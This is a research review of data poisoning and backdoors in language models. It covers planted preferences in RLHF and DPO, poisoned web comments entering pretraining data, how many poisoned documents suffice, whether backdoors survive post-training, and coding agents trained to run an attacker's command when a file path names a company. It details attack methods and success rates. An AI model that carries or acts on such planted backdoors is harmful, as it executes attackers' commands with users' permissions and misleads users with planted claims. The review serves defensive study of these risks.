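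In the main experiments, 200 of 2,000 rated examples came from the attacker. When the researchers asked about an invented animal and offered two answers, the model chose the false one 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack, up from 5% before the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. 100 were enough for a measurable effect, and mixing in 10,000 honest examples didn't remove it.

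Users rarely ask multiple-choice questions, though. When the researchers asked open questions about the same invented facts, the models gave their original answers, even with 40% of 5,000 examples poisoned. In a preliminary test with half of 10,000 examples poisoned, 16% of the answers contained the false claim. An insecure coding habit was much easier to plant and appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions.

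Hillel and colleagues think the results differed because the model could already write both kinds of code, whereas the invented facts contradicted what it had learned. Getting a model to recommend one well-known brand over another might be more like the code case, since it can already praise either, but they didn't test opinions.

The effects were also smaller with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of answers without a reward model. The false claim about the animal appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap for a topic trigger, using DPO with 10% poisoned pairs to make a model negative about AI. The model learned to favour the poisoned answers when it compared the pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to what it wrote.

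One possible explanation given there is that DPO trains the difference between two answers. For a prompt $x$, this can be measured by the margin

$$m(x) = \ln \pi\left(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x\right) - \ln \pi\left(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x\right)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes the answer $y$. Suppose both answers start with a probability of one in a million. If training lowers the rejected one to one in a billion, the margin grows a lot, but the chosen answer is no likelier than before. A forced choice between the two would show complete success, while users would almost never see the planted answer. Multiple-choice results are therefore a poor guide to what people will read.

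### Separating steering from ordinary bias

The best control is a clean model trained in the same way as the poisoned one but without the slant, such as the Alpaca model trained on ordinary answers about Biden. The model before fine-tuning is a weaker control, because any fine-tuning can shift a model's tone.

Control entities show whether the poisoning affects only the target. Yan and colleagues used nine for each topic. The model poisoned against Biden gave negative answers about Kamala Harris 1.5% of the time, up from 0%. For the model poisoned against OpenAI, negative answers about DeepMind rose from 6.2% to 11.5%. With about 200 prompts per model, the DeepMind increase is borderline statistically significant.

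Subtracting the change in the control entity from the change in the target combines the two controls. For OpenAI and DeepMind, this gives $66.0 - 5.3 = 60.7$ points. The difference removes any general increase in the negativity of the model's tone, but it also hides spillover, so it is better to report both changes as well.

The judge must score the opinion expressed about the target rather than the mood of the text, because an answer about Biden's gun policy can describe shootings at length and still be favourable to him. Yan and colleagues asked their judge to rate the sentiment "towards" the topic, whereas the 2021 experiments scored whole summaries. The ToxScreen scoring described earlier likewise leaves out off-topic answers.

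Judges make mistakes too. When Baumgärtner and colleagues checked theirs by hand on 480 samples, it was right 90.2% of the time. If a judge mislabels a share $e$ of answers in both directions, a true rate $r$ appears as

$$r' = e + r\,(1 - 2e)$$

With $e = 0.1$, a clean model that is never negative appears negative 10% of the time, and a true rate of 44.5% appears as 45.6%. Subtracting the clean model's rate removes the false 10%, but the measured steering effect is still only 35.6 points instead of 44.5. If the judge is biased against the target, its errors won't be equal in both directions and the correction is harder.

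Comparing a poisoned model with a clean control can miss planted behaviour if the poisoned model is trained on the wrong mixture of data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can bring out planted behaviour that poisoned data alone doesn't produce. In one experiment, a model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt contained the name Michael. It didn't do so for other names, including two that had never appeared in training.

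Clarke and colleagues argue that a model trained only on the poison can't tell whether the behaviour belongs to the task or the name, because the two always occur together. Clean examples of the task without the name show the model that the behaviour depends on the name. By contrast, ordinary answers about Biden weakened the attack on Alpaca because they paired the trigger with normal behaviour. An auditor who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could wrongly clear it. The experiments mainly used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger models is uncertain.

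None of these measures shows whether the answers persuade readers. A judge can count negative answers about a politician, but the experiments didn't test whether those answers made readers think worse of the politician.

### From small open models to current ones

Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. Across the 12 models in PoisonForge, size had no significant relation to the attack success rate. When Yan and colleagues trained versions of Alpaca with LoRA, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 33.0% at 7 billion parameters to 40.5% at 65 billion. In the instruction-tuning experiments with "James Bond", larger models were easier to turn positive about a phrase, but the 11-billion-parameter model lost less accuracy than the smallest one when the attacker tried to break every task.

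Differences in training limit how far these results generalise more than differences in model size do. These experiments mostly fine-tuned a model once, on a few thousand to tens of thousands of examples, and tested it straight afterwards. Companies do much the same when they adapt an open model with a dataset from the internet, so the results are a direct warning to them. Developers of the leading assistants use several stages of post-training, far more data, and unpublished filters. Later stages could weaken a planted opinion. Partly for this reason, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which studies brand preferences planted in pretraining, tests its models after instruction tuning.

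The GPT-3.5 Turbo result shows that a commercial model could learn a planted opinion from fine-tuning, but the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves, on a copy that only they used. Hillel and colleagues tried their prompts on GPT-5 but didn't train it. They note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate.

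## Poisoned web text in pretraining: how much gets in and how much is enough

Most of the attacks on chat models described above poison post-training data, which outsiders can't easily reach. Pretraining data comes from the open web, where almost anyone can publish. But a few planted pages are a tiny part of that data, and the attacker can't influence the post-training that follows. To affect ordinary users, planted text has to get into the training set, there has to be enough of it to change the model, and the change has to survive post-training. None of the experiments below tests all three steps in a single attack on the live web.

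### From web page to training set

Early research on poisoning usually assumed that the attacker could add examples to the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested this assumption for ten public datasets, most of which pair images with captions. Such a dataset is often just a list of web addresses. Users download the images later, so whoever controls an address at that point decides what they receive. The researchers calculated that controlling 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost $60. Datasets built from periodic copies of Wikipedia had a different weakness, because a copy can preserve a malicious edit that volunteers have since removed.

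Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind at the time. They notified Wikipedia and warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, six of whom adopted a check that compares each downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original.

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset for pretraining language models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues therefore studied the comments that visitors leave on ordinary web pages. They estimated the chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a page would end with that comment in a training set:

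$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{open}) \times P(\text{extracted} \mid \text{open}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{extracted, open})$$

Multiplying the three factors (3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%) gives about 0.13%. The figure in the paper's introduction is 0.15%, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.

For the first factor, the researchers took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in many training sets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the existing comments with planted ones in saved copies of pages, not on live sites, and ran the copies through software that turns web pages into plain text. The software kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

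They then applied the filters used for Dolma 3. Simple rules on things like length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a text-quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. Overall, 5.5% of the pages passed, a similar rate to the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. The filters apply to each page as a whole, so a short planted comment has little effect on whether the page passes.

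The estimate counts every page with comments as open to an attacker, although some sites block automated posts in ways that a saved copy doesn't show. It also relies on one public archive and one set of filters, and the private systems of large AI companies may let through either more or less. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. That comparison assumes that an attacker posts on every page with comments in the archive, and it compares a share of unfiltered pages with a share of a finished dataset.

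Online advertisements failed as a way to get poisoned text into pretraining data. A web page usually loads advertisements from elsewhere when someone opens the page, so their text is missing from the plain text that developers extract.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed planted gibberish and instructions to repeat text, but about two thirds of the planted claims that favoured one thing over another kept their meaning. Rewriting may therefore be least effective against the kind of poison that would matter most to someone asking for a recommendation.

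### How many documents are enough

Researchers used to state the required amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. Even 0.1% of a large model's training data is a lot of text, so the attack seemed to get harder as models grew. Souly and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch.

The researchers trained each model size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget. The largest models therefore trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

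The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish whenever the input ended with a particular string. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the string. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, because the text was then visibly broken. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

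The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. That is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest. Using a fixed percentage would have been misleading, because at 0.00016% the smallest model would have seen about 11 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed.

In this experiment, 250 documents trained the model to write gibberish when someone appended a trigger string to the prompt. An ordinary user would have no reason to type that string, and any reader would notice the gibberish. The model had to learn only one association and then stop writing sensible text. To recommend a certain brand, it would have to recognise many wordings of a question and write a sensible answer with a particular slant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to steer answers to ordinary questions.

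Other planted behaviours needed more poisoned examples than gibberish did. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents never made an agent run the attacker's command after post-training. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden tool calls by agents, reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and it became common only from about 1,000. As with gibberish, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

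Combining the figure of 250 with the estimate for web comments raises a similar problem, because nobody has shown that 250 texts as short as those comments would be enough. At a 0.13% chance per attempt, getting 250 planted pages into a training set would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. But their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would hold about 12,500 tokens of poison, one thirty-fourth of what the 250 documents contained.

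### Why the number can matter more than the share

Souly and colleagues checked their finding on a different behaviour. They continued pretraining a partly trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched languages at similar rates, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

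Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made each one less effective. The researchers suggest that the attack requires a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, but they didn't test this further.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, so that a trigger would switch off its refusals. For $k$ poisoned examples among $n$ in total, they fitted

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

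The exponent $0.86^{k}$ shrinks quickly as $k$ grows, so $n$ soon has little influence. According to this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 20 out of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same points. For the switch to German during pretraining, their best formula didn't contain $n$.

A likely reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so it does little to correct what the poisoned documents taught. A product name, like the common trigger sentences in the keyboard model, also turns up in clean text. Suppose a share $f$ of $N$ clean documents mentions the name, and an attacker adds $k$ more. The attacker then supplies this share of everything the model reads about it:

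$$\frac{k}{k + fN}$$

An invented string appears in no clean documents ($f = 0$), so poisoned documents account for 100% of its mentions in a dataset of any size. For a name that appears in one of every 100,000 clean documents, 250 poisoned documents make up 71% of the mentions in a dataset of 10 million documents, but only 2.4% in a dataset of a billion. If that share determined success, an attacker using a natural trigger would need more poisoned documents as the amount of clean data grew.

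The share of poisoned data may not determine success, though. Most pages that mention a car maker don't compare it with a rival, so they may do little to counteract a planted comparison. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can even help the attacker. When they varied the poisoned share of a fine-tuning set fixed at 30,000 examples, their model answered in German most often, 58.7% of the time, when 30% of the data was poisoned. It never did so when all or none of the data was poisoned. They also found that the attack needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. When they trained a model to adopt a nineteenth-century manner, it did so in 77.3% of triggered answers with 600 poisoned examples, but in only 7.7% with 100 in a training set of the same size.

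The share does matter when the harm is a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$. Their results fit a power law:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $C$ and $a$ are constants for a given model and stage of training. Halder and colleagues prove that if the loss changes smoothly with $\varepsilon$ around its clean optimum, $a$ should be 2, so halving the poison rate would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which suggests that real training violates one of the proof's assumptions. These experiments did not involve a backdoor. Clean text directly counteracts the effect of corrupted text on how the model writes in general, but it doesn't counteract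 what the model learns about an invented trigger string, because the string appears only in the poisoned text.

### What survives post-training

Most people use models that have been trained further after pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data last through that further training. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean example answers and clean preference data.

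A trigger string set off three of the four planted behaviours, making the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger. Its planted text favoured one product over a rival, or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison such as which of two mountains is taller. The test questions were new but covered the same pairs. This one comes closest to an ordinary user's situation, since the change would affect anyone who asked for the comparison.

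The gibberish backdoor lasted best, breaking as many as 100% of answers when the trigger was present. Prompt repetition and the planted preferences also survived, but compliance with harmful requests did not. The trigger still disrupted those models' answers, but they were no more likely to be unsafe than clean models' answers.

The gibberish behaviour survived post-training at a poison rate of 0.001%, but not clearly at 0.0001%. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, these rates correspond to 1 million and 100,000 poisoned tokens. In later experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attack failed with about 168,000 poisoned tokens and worked with 420,000, both of which fall between those amounts. The results are consistent even though the earlier models were tested after post-training and the later ones before it. This suggests that, for this behaviour, post-training added little to the amount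 of poison the attacker needed.

Further training can largely remove some poisoned behaviours. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training by teaching models with a German backdoor to answer in English even when the question was in German. After 2,000 such examples, the backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model had almost vanished. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, where they had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, about 100 examples cut its success rate to below 30%. They accordingly write in their ethics statement that the paper does not demonstrate a successful attack from start to finish.

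This simulation favoured the defender because the training directly opposed the planted behaviour, whereas a real developer doesn't know which behaviour to oppose. Whether training opposes the planted behaviour may also explain the results of Zhang and colleagues. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the opposite of what one of their backdoors did, but nothing in ordinary post-training teaches a model not to write gibberish after a string that is absent from the post-training data.

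### Planted brand preferences

Post-training isn't designed to correct opinions about car makers either, so by this reasoning a planted brand preference should last. Graf and colleagues tested three pairs of brands: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text with planted comparisons, then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety data. For each pair, they used 20 new questions to check whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the attacker's brand than to the same answer with the names swapped.

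At a poison rate of 0.1%, the 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the attacker's brand 71.5% of the time after pretraining, 19 points more than a clean model. After fine-tuning, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The test had 20 questions for each of three pairs, so 2.6 points is only one or two answers in 60 and could easily be chance. More of the preference remained in the smallest model, where the difference was 18.6 points before fine-tuning and 7.4 points after.

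These experiments also repeated the planted text many times. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 52 million tokens of poison, but the planted text for each brand pair came from only 40 short comparisons. At around 50 tokens each, every comparison must have appeared about 26,000 times. A developer could cut that number sharply by removing repeated passages as well as repeated pages.

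Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that planted preferences lasted through post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. This could be because they spread their poison over 100 comparisons, with 40 questions about each, or because the two groups used different post-training data. Neither group tested which difference mattered.

Both groups measured preferences by comparing the probabilities of two prewritten answers. The experiments with direct preference optimisation showed that these relative probabilities can change a lot without changing what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues give an example of free text, in which a fully post-trained model with 7 billion parameters wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California. One example isn't enough to estimate how often users would see such an answer.

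### How the test changes the answer

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, compared several ways of testing the same models. They continued training eight existing models, rather than pretraining from scratch, using 1,000 false statements about capital cities for each target. As controls, they trained the same models on true statements. When they compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals, the models trained on false statements gave the false one a higher probability 95.8% to 100% of the time.

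The researchers then used the same models in a game. A player following a fixed rule had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each question asked whether the capital was one of four named cities, and the player could correct for one wrong answer. Although the fact had looked completely overwritten in the direct test, false training raised the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with the controls.

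Asking a model directly can also miss an effect. At a lower dose of 500 statements, a 1.5-billion-parameter model switched from the true capital to the false one in 18 games. In 12 of these, it still preferred the true capital when asked directly.

A second experiment by Tian and Rizoiu used real misinformation and open questions. Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires had said that police arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a model on the false posts and gave it twelve requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Ten of the requests didn't mention arson. Over three training runs, the model claimed in 15 of 36 answers that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected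 posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

Here ordinary requests did lead the model to produce a planted story in text that a user would read. However, the false posts were in a short additional round of training, where they made up 1.76% of the tokens. The experiment does not show how many such posts would have the same effect in pretraining.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

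Results differ on how model size affects vulnerability to poisoning. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents an attacker needs stays about the same as models grow. Other researchers found that larger models are more vulnerable, for example in the instruction-tuning experiments with "James Bond". For brand preferences after post-training, Graf and colleagues found that larger models are less vulnerable. The experiments differ in what the researchers kept constant as the models grew.

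| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Kept constant across sizes | Stage tested | Effect in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a string | Number of poisoned documents | After pretraining | About the same |
| Zhang and colleagues | Repeating the prompt after a string | Amounts of poisoned and clean text | After post-training | Stronger |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a command | Amounts of poisoned and clean text | After post-training | Stronger |
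| Graf and colleagues | Preferring a brand | Poison rate | After pretraining | Stronger at low poison rates, level at 0.1% |
| Graf and colleagues | Preferring a brand | Poison rate | After post-training | Weaker |

The first three rows are consistent with each other. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, and with a 0.1% poison rate the attack success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean text but the same poison. If larger models learn more from each poisoned document, and additional clean text slightly weakens the effect, the two could roughly cancel out. Souly and colleagues suggest a similar explanation when they compare their results with earlier work.

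The difficulty of the behaviour probably also matters. Even a very small model can write gibberish, so a larger one has little room to do it better. A small model may lack the skill to carry out a more demanding instruction, and its failure then looks like resistance to poisoning. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to prompt repetition but saw no clear pattern for their other three attacks.

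Fine-tuning experiments give some further evidence that larger models need fewer poisoned examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and no more than 15 in a 7-billion-parameter model. This comparison covers only two models from the same family.

Graf and colleagues trained each model in the brand experiments on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a fixed poison rate the larger models also trained on more poisoned tokens. The results look different when models are compared by the number of poisoned tokens. The table below pairs a small and a large model trained on nearly equal amounts of poison, with shifts in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size.

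| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Poison rate | Shift after pretraining | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **About 260,000** | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| **About 280,000** | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| **About 2.6 million** | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| **About 2.8 million** | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |

After pretraining, the two models in each pair had shifted by similar amounts, although the larger one had trained on eleven times as much clean text. This extends the finding of Souly and colleagues to a preference that has no inserted trigger. It is also evidence that ordinary mentions of a brand don't cancel the poison's effect, at least for these brands and model sizes.

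Post-training then removed much more of the shift from the larger model, although both models had been trained on nearly equal amounts of poison. Perhaps a larger model learns more from the same fine-tuning examples, just as it may learn more from the same poison. But post-training doesn't always erase more from a larger model, since the commands planted by Hu and colleagues survived longer post-training best in the largest model. A fixed command tied to a recognisable feature may be more durable than a mild preference between two car makers.

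The choice of test can also determine whether model size seems to matter. Tian and Rizoiu tested three models from one family. When asked directly, the models gave the false capital 97% to 100% of the time at every size. Larger models seemed safer only in the game, where false training raised the share of false choices by 14.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 4.0 points at 1.5 billion and 3.1 points at 3 billion.

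All these pretraining experiments are small compared with commercial training. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the largest one tested for planted brand preferences had 7 billion. The evidence that post-training removes more of a preference from larger models covers only models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Applying any of these results to leading models, which are much larger, is guesswork. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers test this directly by including harmless backdoors of their own in large training runs, at several poison rates, and checking which ones remain in the finished assistant.

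## Agents triggered by ordinary file paths

A planted preference between two brands does no harm until a reader acts on it. When a language model works as an agent, software around it acts on its output directly. This software, known as a harness, gives the model tools, such as one that runs commands in a terminal, and executes the tool calls that the model writes. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoors in coding agents, describe the process as a loop. With $F_\Theta(c_k)$ now standing for the text the model writes, step $k$ is

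$$a_k = F_\Theta(c_k), \qquad o_k = E(a_k), \qquad c_{k+1} = c_k \oplus (a_k, o_k)$$

The context $c_k$ contains the user's request, descriptions of the tools and a record of all previous steps. The model writes an action $a_k$, and the harness executes it ($E$) and adds the result $o_k$ to the context for the next step.

If $a_k$ is a planted command, it does harm when the harness runs it, whether or not anyone reads or believes the output. The damage depends on the agent's permissions, which Syros and colleagues note are often the same as the user's. The context also contains much more text than a chat question, including file names and the output of earlier commands, so a trigger can appear in more places.

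### Insecure suggestions in code completion

The idea of attacking programmers through their own code is older than agents. Code completion tools learn from public code repositories and suggest how to continue a line of code as a programmer types. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, poisoned such tools to make them suggest insecure settings, such as ECB, an encryption mode that reveals which blocks of a message are identical.

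As in the film-review attack, the attacker can't change the input, so the trigger has to be a place where programmers make a security decision anyway, such as a line that selects an encryption mode.

In a test on a tool based on GPT-2, the attack raised the probability that ECB was the top suggestion from 0% to 100%. A second version targeted a single repository and raised the probability there from 0% to 73%, while the tool almost never put ECB first in other repositories. Targeting one repository was possible because files from the same project, company or developer often share a distinctive line, such as a copyright notice, and the model can learn to make the insecure suggestion only in files with that line.

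In three case studies, the targeted attack made the insecure option less likely in other people's code. The tool's confidence in an obsolete security protocol rose from 6.0% to 98.2% in the target project but fell from 12.4% to 0.7% elsewhere. That drop was measured on only four files, so its exact size is unreliable. Accuracy on unrelated completions fell from 92.6% to 91.1% at worst.

These figures are for model poisoning, and an attacker who can only add files to public repositories is in a weaker position. The models are also far smaller than current coding models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

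In later work, the programmer still supplies the trigger. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes TrojanPuzzle, an attack that makes a model recommend vulnerable code when it completes certain function calls. AISLE's company blog post *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a coding model whose trigger is the codebase that a file comes from. The post compares this with an earlier Anthropic experiment in which the trigger was the year mentioned in the prompt.

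A programmer can reject a bad suggestion. An agent with permission to run commands may not give anyone that chance.

### A company's name in a file path

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining text could make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. In their scenario, the attacker can add text to the pretraining data but knows nothing about the model or its later training.

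All the post-training data was clean. The models first learned from about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them about using a terminal, then from 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks that a program could check. Hu and colleagues trained each poisoned model three times with different random seeds.

Each model had one of two planted triggers. The natural trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", the name of the company where several of the researchers work. All the paths were invented. An employee who asks the agent to set up a server from a file in the company's folder supplies this trigger by giving the file's path. The inserted trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks. In the main test, it appeared in a chat message, log excerpt or similar text attached to an unrelated request, as in a prompt injection.

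The table shows how often the fully trained agents wrote the attacker's command. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Parameters | Path, single attempt | Path, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6 billion** | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| **1.7 billion** | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| **4 billion** | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

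The averages include runs with very different results. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the path result for 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The range was narrower for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 87.9% to 96.7%.

The figures also come from the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. With the other kind, the 4-billion-parameter model's results for 32 attempts were 3.2% for the path and 0.0% for the rare string. A poison rate of 0.1% therefore doesn't guarantee a working backdoor.

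Post-training made the backdoor more visible. In one of the three runs with 4 billion parameters, the path produced the command for only 1.3% of requests after pretraining, even with 32 attempts at each. A developer who tested only that pretrained model could have missed the backdoor. Hu and colleagues explain that the model hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the test. After the first stage of post-training, the rate was at least 83.8% in every run. The next two stages barely changed the average, which went from 92.0% to 91.3% and then 92.7%.

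### One attempt or thirty-two

The headline result of 92.7% is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 sampled outputs contained the command. On a single attempt, the agent wrote the command 50.9% of the time.

If $p_i$ is the chance that one attempt at request $i$ produces the command, the two measures over $m$ requests are

$$\text{single attempt} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i, \qquad \text{any of 32} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1 - (1 - p_i)^{32}\right]$$

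With the rare string, the average $p_i$ was 1.8%. If every request had that same chance, about 44% of them would produce the command at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have been concentrated in a small group of requests. On the requests where the string worked at least once, it worked in roughly 17% of attempts.

Hu and colleagues prefer the figure for 32 attempts because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But an agent in use at a company would mostly receive different requests, whereas the test repeated the same request 32 times. For 32 different requests drawn at random, the chance of at least one success depends on the single-attempt average $\bar{p}$:

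$$1 - (1 - \bar{p})^{32}$$

The chance is about 44% for the rare string and almost 100% for the path. With the path trigger, two requests give a 76% chance. So the 32-attempt figures overstate the risk to a person who makes one request and understate it for a company whose employees make many.

They also shrink the difference between the triggers. The path was about 28 times as successful as the rare string on a single attempt, but about nine times as successful over 32 attempts.

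### What the controls show

Models trained without poison never wrote the command, even when the request contained a trigger, so the poison was the cause. After post-training, the poisoned models also never wrote it in response to 300 ordinary terminal requests with no trigger. When a neutral identifier replaced the rare string in the tasks used to test it, at most 0.06% of outputs were false activations.

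The path trigger also generalised beyond the paths in the poisoned text, so the model hadn't simply memorised a list of them. None of the 982 paths in the main test had appeared in that text. After the first stage of post-training, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% on these new paths and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned text. The final single-attempt rates were 50.9% and 50.0%, respectively.

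Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they started the terminal command correctly in 67.2% of test cases and matched the whole reference command in 11.5%, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean model.

Hu and colleagues don't report testing the poisoned models on the same setup requests with the company's name removed or replaced by another company's, so their results can't show how much the name itself mattered. Souly and colleagues used this kind of near-trigger test for an inserted string. The model in Hu and colleagues' study might also write the command for other setup requests that mention a file. If so, the attack would be less precise than it looks, and a tester with no connection to the company could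 discover it.

The comparison between the two triggers has a similar problem, because some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% could come from the tasks. The path tests consisted of setup requests, while the researchers removed download, install and setup tasks from the rare-string tests because those might act as triggers themselves. An agent may be more likely to run an unfamiliar command while setting up a machine than while searching a log file.

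Regardless of these percentages, the path trigger has a practical advantage for an attacker, because a company can't ban its own name from its file paths.

### Fewer poisoned documents

The 0.1% poison rate here meant about 500,000 documents. If each attempt had the 0.13% chance that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, getting that many into a training set would take nearly 400 million attempts. The practicality of an attack therefore depends on how many poisoned documents it needs, and there is little evidence on that number.

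The main series of tests at lower poisoning rates used only the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model and one training run per rate. Over 32 attempts, the success rate fell from 20.0% at the full poisoning rate to 0.8% with 50,000 documents, then rose to 1.4% with 2,500. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to chance differences between runs. With 2,500 documents, the success rate on single attempts was 0.07%. The model never wrote the command on the same tasks without the string, so some trace of the backdoor remained.

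Such differences can be large. In another run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, with 50,000 poisoned documents, reached 20.8% over 32 attempts. The three models of that size trained on 100 billion tokens had about ten times as many poisoned documents, but none exceeded 9.4%.

Hu and colleagues tried the path trigger with less poison in a few additional runs. In the two smaller models, even 2,500 poisoned documents weren't enough for the trigger to work in the finished agent. In the largest model, 250 documents had no effect, and they report no path results between that number and the full 500,000. The minimum number of documents needed for the study's most successful attack could be anywhere in that range.

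### Poisoned datasets and model checkpoints

Attackers can also compromise an agent through routes other than pretraining. Many developers start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters that someone else has published, or fine-tune a model on a public dataset. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray*, a November post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can both make coding agents run an attacker's code.

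Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware in a model file can run as soon as someone loads the file, and that ordinary scanning tools are the first defence against it. The backdoor in a poisoned checkpoint is instead part of the parameters, so these tools have no malicious program to find, and the harmful command doesn't exist until the model writes it.

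Three signatories of the November post also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which gives detailed results for checkpoints. Syros and colleagues backdoored models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and ran them in three coding harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. The trigger was a string inserted into something the agent read while working, such as a file. They counted an attack as successful only if the planted action had its intended effect on the test machine, which is a stricter test than checking for a command in the model's output. The highest success rate was 96.2%.

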